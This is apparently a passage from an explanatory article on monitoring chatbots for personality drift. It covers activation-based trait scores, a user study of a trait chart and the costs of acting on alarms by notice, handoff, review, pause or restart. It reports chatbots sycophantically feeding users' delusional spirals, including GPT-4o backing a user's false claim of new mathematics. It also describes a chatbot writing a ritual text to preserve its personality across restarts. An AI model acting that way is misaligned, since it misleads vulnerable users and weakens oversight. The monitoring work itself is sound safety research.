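The chatbot was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. For each of six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree), the researchers found a direction in the model's activations that separates replies with the trait from replies with its opposite. The score at each turn is the position of the model's activations along this direction just before it begins its reply. The calculation is the same as for the Assistant Axis, except for the scaling.

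All 246 participants first chatted for ten minutes without a display. For a second chat, the researchers randomly assigned 81 to no display, 85 to a fixed chart computed from the system prompt, and 80 to a chart that changed at every turn. The changing chart also included a history of each trait and a notice of the largest swing. Afterwards, the participants rated the chatbot on the six traits. The researchers measured the participants' error as the typical distance between these ratings and the model's average scores.

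People given a chart, whether fixed or changing, made errors 0.36 standard deviations smaller than people without one. Errors were 0.32 standard deviations smaller with the changing chart than with the fixed one (*p* = 0.037). Participants without a chart became more confident over the study that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, while those with a chart did not.

The main weakness is that the chart displayed the same scores that defined the right answer. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation, so they could not just copy a number from the screen. But someone who remembered roughly what the chart had shown would do well even if the scores were wrong. The researchers had checked the scores against trait levels written into system prompts, and people had rated a sample of those prompts, but nobody independently rated the replies participants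 received.

One participant, P224, asked for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration. P224 looked at the changing chart and decided to ignore it, saying "I can read how the AI responded". P224 found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The model's empathy score had been negative at every turn, with an average of −0.38, so the study counts this as a large error. The researchers acknowledge, however, that the replies read as supportive. P224 may have been right about the replies, and the score may have been measuring something other than empathy. That is at least as likely as the model having a coldness that showed in its activations but not in its text. Ratings of the replies by people who had not seen the chart would help to decide between these explanations.

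The scores were also weak on sycophancy, the trait most relevant to spirals. In simulations, messages written to make the assistant sycophantic raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06, while messages written to bring out empathy raised its empathy score by 0.66. A user in Brooks's position might have seen almost no change on the sycophancy chart. The study did not test whether people who see drift change the subject, check a claim elsewhere or stop.

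### What to do when the alarm sounds

How sure a detector has to be depends on what happens next. If acting on a correct alarm prevents harm of size *B*, and acting on a wrong one costs *C*, acting is worthwhile when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*,

where *p* is again the share of alarms that are right. For the detector that is right in 15% of its alarms, the benefit has to be at least 5.5 times the cost of a mistake. If only 1.2% are right, it has to be about 79 times.

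A short notice to the user easily meets this condition, because a wrong one wastes only a few seconds. It should appear outside the chat, so that the model's replies cannot explain it away, as ChatGPT's might have done with Brooks. But users learn to ignore notices that are usually wrong, and someone deep in a spiral may trust the chatbot more than the warning. Passing the conversation to a more careful model, as OpenAI planned for cases of acute distress, does not depend on the user's cooperation, and a mistake does little more than slow the answer.

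Human reviewers can catch what programs misread, but a false alarm exposes a private conversation to a stranger. If the reviewer or an automatic system then alerts a parent, a teenager who was writing a sad short story may suffer much more than wasted time. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The threshold for alerting a parent or the police should be much higher than for a notice, and a person should confirm the alarm first. Moore and colleagues suggest that crisis responders could join flagged chats directly, since many of the 19 users had repeated crises and helpline numbers may not have been enough. That would help only if responders joined in time, so the detection delay has to include the wait for a reviewer.

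Tabletowo's *Nowe ograniczenie w ChatGPT. OpenAI wreszcie bierze na siebie odpowiedzialność?* reports that OpenAI has also enabled ChatGPT to pause a conversation when it detects a fixation on violence or thoughts of harming others. A pause stops the chatbot from making things worse, but a mistaken pause cuts off someone who may be asking for help.

If the accumulated text changed the model's behaviour, starting a new conversation goes furthest towards removing the cause. Adler recommends that companies encourage this more often, and OpenAI says it already does, according to Zeff. But a forced restart after a false alarm could destroy hours of work for a user halfway through a long contract or program. Restarting would also do little against drift that returns quickly, like the shift in style that appeared after a single message in one of the coding sessions.

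The spirals in the log study continued through many restarts. Half of the conversations had no more than 14 messages, yet the beliefs carried over from one to the next. One user had the chatbot write a ritual text to preserve its personality and pasted it into new conversations. A restart can also remove the warning signs along with the drift, a problem that OpenAI's safety summaries address.

A summary of the work so far would make a restart less disruptive, but somebody has to check it. In Şenol's ledger dialogues, a program that knew the correct state wrote the summary. If GPT-4o had summarised Brooks's project for a fresh chat, it might have opened with the false claim that he had discovered a new form of mathematics.
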